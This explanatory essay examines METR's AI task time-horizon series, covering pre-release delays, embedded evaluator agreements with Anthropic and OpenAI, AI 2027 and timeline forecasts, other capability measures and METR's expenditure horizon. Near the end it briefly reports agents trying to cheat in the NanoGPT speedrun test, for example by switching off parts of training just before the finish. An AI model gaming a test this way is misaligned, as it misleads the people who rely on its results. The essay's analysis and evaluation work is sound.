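METR publishes a horizon only after a model becomes public, but companies use their models before that. METR warned in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. It later tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* relays METR's account that each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

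METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers still take a risk when they share this information. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

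METR's forecasts allow for unreleased models. In its Codex-Max report, it assumed that OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release, and started its projection from that earlier date. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in its 20-hour upper limit, but readers still don't know how long OpenAI had the model before releasing it.

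The projection's worst case for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, and METR estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because METR had projected only OpenAI's models and used the older task suite, but it shows the risk of using one company's releases to set a limit for the whole industry.

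### How the wait before release can bend the trend

If every company held every model for two months before releasing it, METR's trend line would be two months too far to the right, but its slope would be correct. The delay would distort the slope only if it got longer or shorter over time.

Suppose the horizon of the best model inside the companies doubles every four months, or three times a year. The table shows how fast horizons would appear to grow if models were plotted by release date and the delay before release changed over that year.

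| Wait before release, at the start and end of the year | Time between first and last release | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, 2 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 months, 1 month | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1 month, 4 months | 15 months | 5 months |

If the real doubling time is D and the wait shrinks by c months for every month of development, the apparent doubling time is D × (1 − c). When the wait grows, c is negative. In the second row, the wait shrinks by three months in twelve, so c is 0.25 and a real doubling time of four months appears to be three. A reader of the chart would see a clear acceleration even though AI development had not sped up.

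The real series could contain an error of this size. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 273 days apart, and on METR's January figures the horizon doubled every 113 days between them. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.5 before release for two months longer than Sonnet, the same progress would have taken 213 days, with a doubling time of 88 days, compared with 138 days if it had held Opus 4.5 for two months less. Over the whole period from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, a two-month change in the delay before release would shift the doubling time by less than 3%.

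A company that fears a competitor may shorten its wait before releasing a model, while one that finds undesirable behavior in testing may lengthen it, as NPR notes. Shortening the wait can exaggerate progress only for a while, because the wait can't fall below zero, but it can lengthen without limit. If AI began to speed up AI research, a company might keep its best model for its own researchers, and the public chart could show steady or even slower growth while progress inside the company accelerated.

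### The promises of autumn 2026

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could learn what a chart of public models leaves out. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their developers had not intended, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. At the end of the month, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

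Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies offered less generous terms in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One proposal would have barred people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would be hard on a small organization that assesses several. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

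On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that reports disclose redactions and limits on access. It already reports on redactions in some of its reviews. In a review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. It judged that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and that publishing any of the five passages would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

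A day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what was removed. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators start with less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its approval to publish.

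The evaluators also differ in how independent they are from Anthropic. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR comes closer to that standard than Accenture does because it refuses company money.

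OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, including Apollo Research, on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI says evaluators will get some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

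Embedded staff could help the horizon series most by finding out when each model first became usable inside the company. METR could then plot horizons against those dates and see whether changes in the wait before release had altered the trend. Anthropic's terms might allow METR to publish such a chart, or at least to object publicly if the company redacted the dates. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so METR may not get the same information there.

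## How the falling doubling time has been read

In its original paper, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours by the summer of 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in September 2027 if it doubled every four. METR had too few models from 2024 and early 2025 to tell which pace was right.

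Later results supported the hint of a faster pace. By September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would have reached about 5 hours at the slower pace and about 20 at the faster one. Astra's reported horizon is about a work week, longer than both projections, though METR measured it on new tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates.

In its announcement, METR wrote that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense", but that the real-world impact was unclear.

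### Newman's warning

The paper projected that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real software work. Many readers took this as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace most workers, within the same period. Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts that it was not, since a forecast of AGI would also have to assume that the results carry over to other kinds of work. He agreed that this would be momentous if true, because few jobs need much planning more than a month ahead. But METR had left out the kinds of problem that models were worst at.

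He also doubted that other skills would improve at the same rate. He compared them to manufactured goods, many of which get cheaper as factories make more of them, but at different rates. The price of wind turbines, for example, has fallen more slowly than that of solar panels. AI might likewise improve quickly at programming and slowly at negotiating with a supplier.

A later finding supports this part of the warning. In November 2026 METR still found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America. Newman also thought the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument looks weaker now because it relied on a pace of progress that frontier models have since exceeded.

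### AI 2027 and the test of GPT-5

One of those aggressive forecasts, *AI 2027*, was published in April 2025, within weeks of METR's paper, by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* uses METR's measure but projects that each doubling will take less time than the one before.

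After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's forum thread compared it with the forecast, which called for an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. The commenter considered this strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth and couldn't see how any model would reach about eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had also projected a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, and the best model had 75%.

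They were right about 2025. The longest 50% horizon of any model released that year was about six hours, for GPT-5.2, and 80% horizons are several times shorter. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached an 80% horizon of four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. The forecast had allowed about nine months for this and it took twelve, so progress ran at about 75% of the predicted speed. This comparison slightly favours the forecast, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its March 2026 correction lengthened every model's 80% horizon.

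Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, reached a similar figure from a wider set of predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

On such a steep curve, a delay of a few months soon becomes a very large gap. Naam writes that by November 2026 the scenario had models completing tasks that take people months, while Astra's reported horizon was about a week. The gap shows that the forecast was too high, but it doesn't settle whether growth is faster than exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only if doubling times keep getting shorter, and METR's estimates since January 2026 don't show this.

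### The alarm of 2026

METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Press accounts tended to attribute the faster pace to particular models. A New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in April describes the trend line as turning sharply upward with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so that the horizon now doubles every three to four months. In METR's January figures, however, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of 188 days. The 89-day figure came from leaving out older models and had little to do with that step.

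In February METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then 14 and a half hours. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from a few days later, the result took the mood "from feverish to panicked". One METR researcher wrote to his old college friends that he now felt very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Joel Becker, also of METR, told Sky News that progress was accelerating and that he had stopped paying into a pension. He also said METR's staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing. The report concluded that progress might be speeding up but could just as easily be slowing down.

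Mythos Preview caused another round of excitement in May, and Marcus objected that only the 50% chart had reached its upper limit. Neither model changed the fitted trend much, so the doubling time barely moved during the months of greatest alarm. The writer Dror Poleg keeps a dashboard based on METR's results file, and with models up to April 2026 it shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days since 2019. METR's January figures for the same periods were 131 and 196 days. METR's correction in March slightly lowered its estimate of recent growth, so without it the new models might have shortened the doubling times a bit further.

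### Four explanations

The most common explanation for the shorter doubling time is a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, which produced the "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies at first used little of their computing power for this training, so they could increase it very quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 and still use only about a third of the total for it. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. On this view, growth in the task horizon should slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling about every seven months.

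Even a temporary speed-up would leave horizons lastingly ahead of the old trend. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, they would be about ten times longer than under the old pace, equivalent to two extra years of progress at that pace.

A second explanation is that the faster pace will last, because companies keep finding improvements as valuable as the reasoning models were. A third is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the doubling time should keep falling. The fourth is that the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks, errors in its estimates of how long the tasks take people, or chance.

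The table gives predictions for September 2026 based on these explanations. Each prediction starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The exact paces are illustrative.

| Explanation | Doubling time during 2026 | Horizon by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | rises from 3.5 to 7 months over the year | 21 hours |
| Lasting new trend | stays at 3.5 months | 34 hours |
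| AI speeds up AI research | 3.5 months, then 10% less for each further doubling | 41 hours |
| Artifact of tasks and noise | 7 months | 13 hours |

Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is not strong evidence for the third explanation, although it appears to support it. If METR's estimates of the longest human times are off by a factor of two, the real figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, a range that includes the first three predictions. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported in November is what you would expect from a lasting trend.

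The timing also counts against the third explanation. The doubling time fell in 2024, when the best models' horizons went from about 5 minutes to about 40. Models that failed most tasks longer than an hour can't have done much to speed up an AI company's research. AI could have caused a further acceleration in late 2025 or 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it did at that company, but no further acceleration appears in the horizon series.

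A measurement artifact could account for part of the fall but probably not all of it. The doubling time fell 55%, from 196 days for the trend since 2019 to 89 days for the trend since 2024. None of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though they could not test every possible bias. The pace also stayed fast when Kinniment and colleagues added many new tasks, but most of the human times in the expanded suite are estimates, so it is a poor check on errors in those times.

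The first two readings remain. They agree about what happened in 2024 but differ over what comes next. Growth didn't slow early in 2026, but it could still slow in 2027. For now, the simplest reading of the series is that a faster trend began with reasoning models and hasn't yet faded.

### How the AI Futures Project gets from horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to turn the doubling time into a forecast. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

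To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters need three numbers: the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would have, the present doubling time, and how much the doubling time changes as AI improves. The full model uses the horizon to work out how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires, then simulates how fast companies will reach that amount.

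In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simplified calculation, this change brings the date forward by a little over six months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's working month of 167 hours makes a working year about 2,000 hours. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, so a one-year horizon is 500 times longer, or about 9 doublings away, and a three-year horizon is 1,500 times longer, or about 10.6 doublings away. The difference is log₂ 3, about 1.6 doublings, whatever the starting horizon.

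| Doubling time | One year required | Three years required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | May 2030 | February 2031 |
| 4 months | April 2029 | October 2029 |
| 4 months, then 10% less for each further doubling | April 2028 | July 2028 |

The other two assumptions affect the date more. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which makes the date for a three-year horizon 16 months earlier. Letting each doubling take 10% less time than the last makes it another 15 months earlier. On that assumption, even an infinite horizon is only 40 months away, so the choice of required horizon makes little difference. METR's data can't show whether the 10% is right, so this assumption has the least evidence behind it, though its effect on the date is among the largest.

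The requirement is largely a judgment. Nobody has observed an AI that could replace a company's engineers, so the requirement can't be calibrated against one. Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast both through its measured horizon and through the impression it made on Kokotajlo, so the forecast is more sensitive to this one model than it might seem.

### Three updates in one year

In the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the changes mainly to METR's new figures and called the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They also cited the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

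By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become much less comfortable with the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described two "huge weaknesses". The first was that they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second was that people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should speed up.

They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. In the simplest version of the second method, the extra speed doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,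 or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The present speed-up is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's employees put it at about 4. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be.

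Their overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, if companies went as fast as they technically could. The ranges were very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

The November update changed the outlook far more than either of the others, and this time task horizons had little to do with the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the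 group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. The five simple extrapolations in the update start from measures such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does and employees' own reports of how much it helps them, rather than from METR's time horizons. They mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

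A forecast that moves this much in three months warrants some caution in either direction. The group said it had published quickly because of the urgency and couldn't yet explain with much confidence why its model had been wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates are in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, even with no effort to slow down.

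### Public uses and METR's cautions

The chart has an audience well beyond forecasters. Marcus noted in 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that it had already reached the Financial Times. According to Witkin, Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in a 2025 letter that METR's benchmark was many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the chart to readers interested in policy and calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

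Companies and investors have a more direct interest in the series. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for longer time horizons, and some people say, with only slight exaggeration, that the chart is supporting the global stock market. Infobae reports Anthropic's figure of nearly double the old pace, but that figure comes from the company's internal index and is not a change in METR's doubling time.

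METR's staff have often tried to temper these readings. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, said in an interview quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". Rein told AXRP in 2025 that there were big questions about how well the exponential trend would continue. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in the New York Times article that she wasn't sure how long it would last. Thompson concluded that AI's future would be more chaotic than skeptics believe but less economically important than most enthusiasts predict.

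Even so, METR's staff do not necessarily find the trend reassuring. When the same reporter asked its research leaders for the chance that an intelligence explosion would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Chris Painter, METR's president, said this was the first year it felt as though companies might fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Mother Jones reports that by November his colleague Ajeya Cotra was saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also called for far more concrete and better evidence.

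## How the series compares with other measures

If AI progress sped up in 2024, the change should also appear in measures other than METR's. Other groups track progress with their own tasks and units, and their results help show whether the shorter doubling time is peculiar to METR's task suite.

| Measure | What it counts | Who runs it | Published so far | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of mostly software tasks, in human working time | METR | About monthly to May 2026, then November | Faster since 2024, no clear change after that |
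| Cyber horizon | Length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time | UK AI Security Institute | Occasional estimates | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined score on many benchmarks | Epoch AI | Regular updates as models come out | Faster from April 2024, then steady |
| Success on real research tasks | Share of delegated tasks that agents complete | OpenAI | September and November 2026 | Too few comparable figures |
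| Success on real research tasks | Much the same | Google DeepMind | Once, with Gemini 4 Argon | One period only |
| Expenditure horizon | Budget up to which an agent is cheaper than a person | METR | Once, in July 2026 | One round of tests |

### The British cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that developed the testing software METR now uses, produces the measure most similar to METR's. It estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. The institute first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were above even the 4.7-month trend.

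A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. The drop from 8 months to 4.7 is nearly the same in proportion as METR's drop from about 7 months to about 4, which makes it less likely that METR's speed-up comes from a quirk of its tasks.

The two series aren't fully independent, though. Cybersecurity is one of the main fields in METR's own suite, and both organizations test many of the same models. The British revision also shares a weakness with METR's shorter trend lines, because giving recent models more weight can produce a faster estimate without showing when the pace changed. A few models above a trend line could be the start of a steeper trend or a single jump. Even a real acceleration in hacking skill would be only weak evidence about AI research, because finding a hole in a company's network is a different job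 from training a better model.

### A steady index and an exponential horizon

The research organization Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on Epoch's, so the difference between 14 and 16.4 is poor evidence of a further speed-up.

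An index that climbs by the same 15 points every year makes a straight line on an ordinary chart, while METR's horizons make a curve that shoots upward. The two can still describe the same progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, relays a rule of thumb that connects them. Among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In symbols,

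H = H₀ × 2^(ΔI / 5)

where H₀ is a model's 80% horizon and H is the horizon of another model whose index is ΔI points higher. Adding points to the index multiplies the horizon, much as adding decibels multiplies the power of a sound. If the index rises by r points a year, the horizon doubles every 60/r months.

| Index points per year | Implied doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 8 (roughly the pace before April 2024) | 7.5 months |
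| 14 | 4.3 months |
| 15 | 4 months |
| 16.4 | 3.7 months |

These doubling times are very close to METR's, which were about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, and about 3.6 months in its November report. Both measures therefore suggest that progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been fast and fairly even since. For the horizon's doubling time to fall again, from four months to three, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year instead of 15. The public index hasn't done that, although Anthropic's internal index began rising faster in October 2025.

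Some of this agreement is built in, because the rule was derived from METR's horizons. The rule is also sensitive to small errors in the index. If a model's index were two points too high, its estimated 80% horizon would be 32% too long, and an index five points too high would double the estimate. The rule is safest within the range of the models used to derive it, which ends with Claude Mythos Preview and an 80% horizon of four hours. Beyond that, nobody knows whether the horizon will still double with every five points on the index. And as Lewis's objection implies, the index may show steady progress only because of how Epoch spaced the points.

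### What OpenAI's agents do with real work

The index and the horizon are both based on test questions, which differ from the work that an AI company's employees do. OpenAI has tried to measure how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. It estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

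EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that success in these figures means the agent finished without human intervention. For its September report, OpenAI instead had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Because OpenAI changed its method, the September report's monthly results for January to July can't simply be joined to the November ones to see whether improvement sped up. OpenAI has given no date for another update.

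Human help makes a large difference to what these agents seem able to do. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents completed 40% of such tasks but needed help with more than half of those, they would complete fewer than 20% without help.

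The increase since March is also partly due to what people chose to delegate, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices of task could both explain it. Success varies widely by type of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

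Suppose agents succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and never improve at either. If the easier kind makes up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23%. If its share grows to 45%, the overall rate rises to about 32%. That rise is roughly two fifths of the increase OpenAI reported. To explain the whole increase, the share would have to reach 72%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible, since people quickly learn which tasks agents do badly.

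The success rates could instead understate the improvement if the tasks within each length band became harder or vaguer as researchers came to trust their agents. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks than before.

### Naam's argument about levels

Naam thinks the data from inside the companies show that METR's chart is badly misleading as a guide to real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He then uses the index to estimate what METR's scale would give for the same companies' models, and gets about 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 times as long).

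The extrapolation from the index is not the main source of the gap. The extrapolated values are only about one doubling beyond the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be around ten hours on the simplified curve. Compared directly with Mythos Preview's four hours, OpenAI's figure is still 15 times shorter and Google's 27 times shorter.

But the minutes on the two scales may not be comparable, because OpenAI's staff know their systems and METR's contractors are new to each task. Naam accepts this and says the difference may be as much as tenfold. If it is tenfold, the remaining gap is 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google. METR found differences that large between contractors and maintainers on small fixes, but its benchmark tasks need less background knowledge, so a tenfold difference is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than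 the middle.

Gaps this large between kinds of work are also normal in METR's own estimates. METR's cross-domain study found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with two to three hours for METR's software tasks.

Choosing an 80% success rate probably matters as much as any of this. Unlike METR's vetted tasks, real requests are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools don't work. These problems cause failures on short tasks as well as long ones, and the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to them. The table uses the simplified curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours on clean tasks, then includes a share of tasks that fail regardless of length.

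| Tasks that fail at any length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 19% | 2.5 hours | 3 minutes |

At 20%, the agent would have no 80% horizon, even if it could do any clean four-hour task half the time. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That may be true of the claim that real work is harder than METR's tasks, but judging by the table, an error of a few percentage points in the adjustment could halve or double the 16-minute estimate.

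Naam is right that a model with an 80% horizon of several hours on METR's chart can't be trusted with several hours of an AI researcher's work, which is what most readers care about. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because it combines the difficulty of real work with differences in whose time is measured, how people wrote the request and what counts as finishing a task without help.

### Do the growth rates disagree too?

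A fixed gap between test tasks and real ones would not change the doubling time, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. A growing gap would be a more serious problem for the intelligence-explosion argument than a fixed one.

One can make a rough check with OpenAI's November figures by treating the geometric midpoints of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical lengths and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

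| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 12.7 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at close to METR's pace of doubling every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Both results come from the same four numbers. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon. With only two points for each curve, it is impossible to tell how well the curve fits, and the 80% values lie far below two hours, where the data begin. October's value matches Naam's adjusted 16 minutes partly by luck. Still, the calculation supports his conclusion that the 80% horizon grew slowly, and it shows that this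 conclusion doesn't extend to the 50% horizon, which is METR's headline measure.

You would expect a flatter curve if researchers started sending their agents vaguer requests. Suppose the agent in the earlier table doubles its horizon on clean tasks from four hours to eight, while the share of tasks that fail at any length rises from 10% to 15%. Its 80% horizon stays at 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon rises from 3.2 hours to 5.6. Someone who looked only at the 80% horizon would conclude that the agent had not improved.

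There are also reasons to doubt the faster figure. If changes in what researchers delegate account for nine of the 23 percentage points gained on two-to-four-hour tasks, the doubling time implied by that band alone rises from 4.6 months to a little over seven, no faster than METR's long-run trend. Performance on test tasks may also improve unusually fast because of how people choose the tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. That leaves out the many tasks in real work that will stay out of reach for longer.

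Google has published results for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate. Naam's comparison covers four months, in which METR's trend predicts about one doubling. A change in the mix of tasks could hide a single doubling or create the appearance of one. The growth rates may well differ, particularly at high success rates, but showing this would take at least a year of data from an unchanged method.

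### Measuring in money

A time horizon leaves out cost. An agent that can improve a training program is of little use to an AI company if a human engineer would do it for less. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon. It compares estimates of how much improvement a human and an agent each achieve for a given budget, counting labor, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep finding more. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the human's improvement overtakes the agent's.

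METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are useful evidence about AI research because the task resembles real work at an AI company, many people have recorded what their progress required, and agents can compete on similar terms. Between May 2024 and the test, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

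To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs roughly $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain.

The agents started from a version of the program that people had already heavily optimized, and each run could spend up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, the budget at which a person and the best agent would each be expected to gain about 1.3%. At $10,000, a person would gain about 4%, while no agent got much beyond 1.5%.

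The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He praised one of GPT-5.5's optimizations and thought most of the rest were adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which is in the same range as METR's time horizons for the best models of early 2026. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the expenditure horizon depends on wages and on how much easy improvement is left. If human work cost $300 an hour, every positive horizon would at least double without any change in the agents. Agents would also probably have done better against human costs on a program that nobody had spent two years making faster.

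This test can't show whether progress is accelerating, because METR has published only one round and a horizon that starts at zero has no doubling time. Newer models did better than older ones, but that round left out several models that were new at the time, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so its results were soon out of date even as a measure of current ability. The test does give a reason for caution about long time horizons, since models with horizons of many hours had still contributed very little to a real optimization problem on which the total human effort was worth an estimated $250,000.

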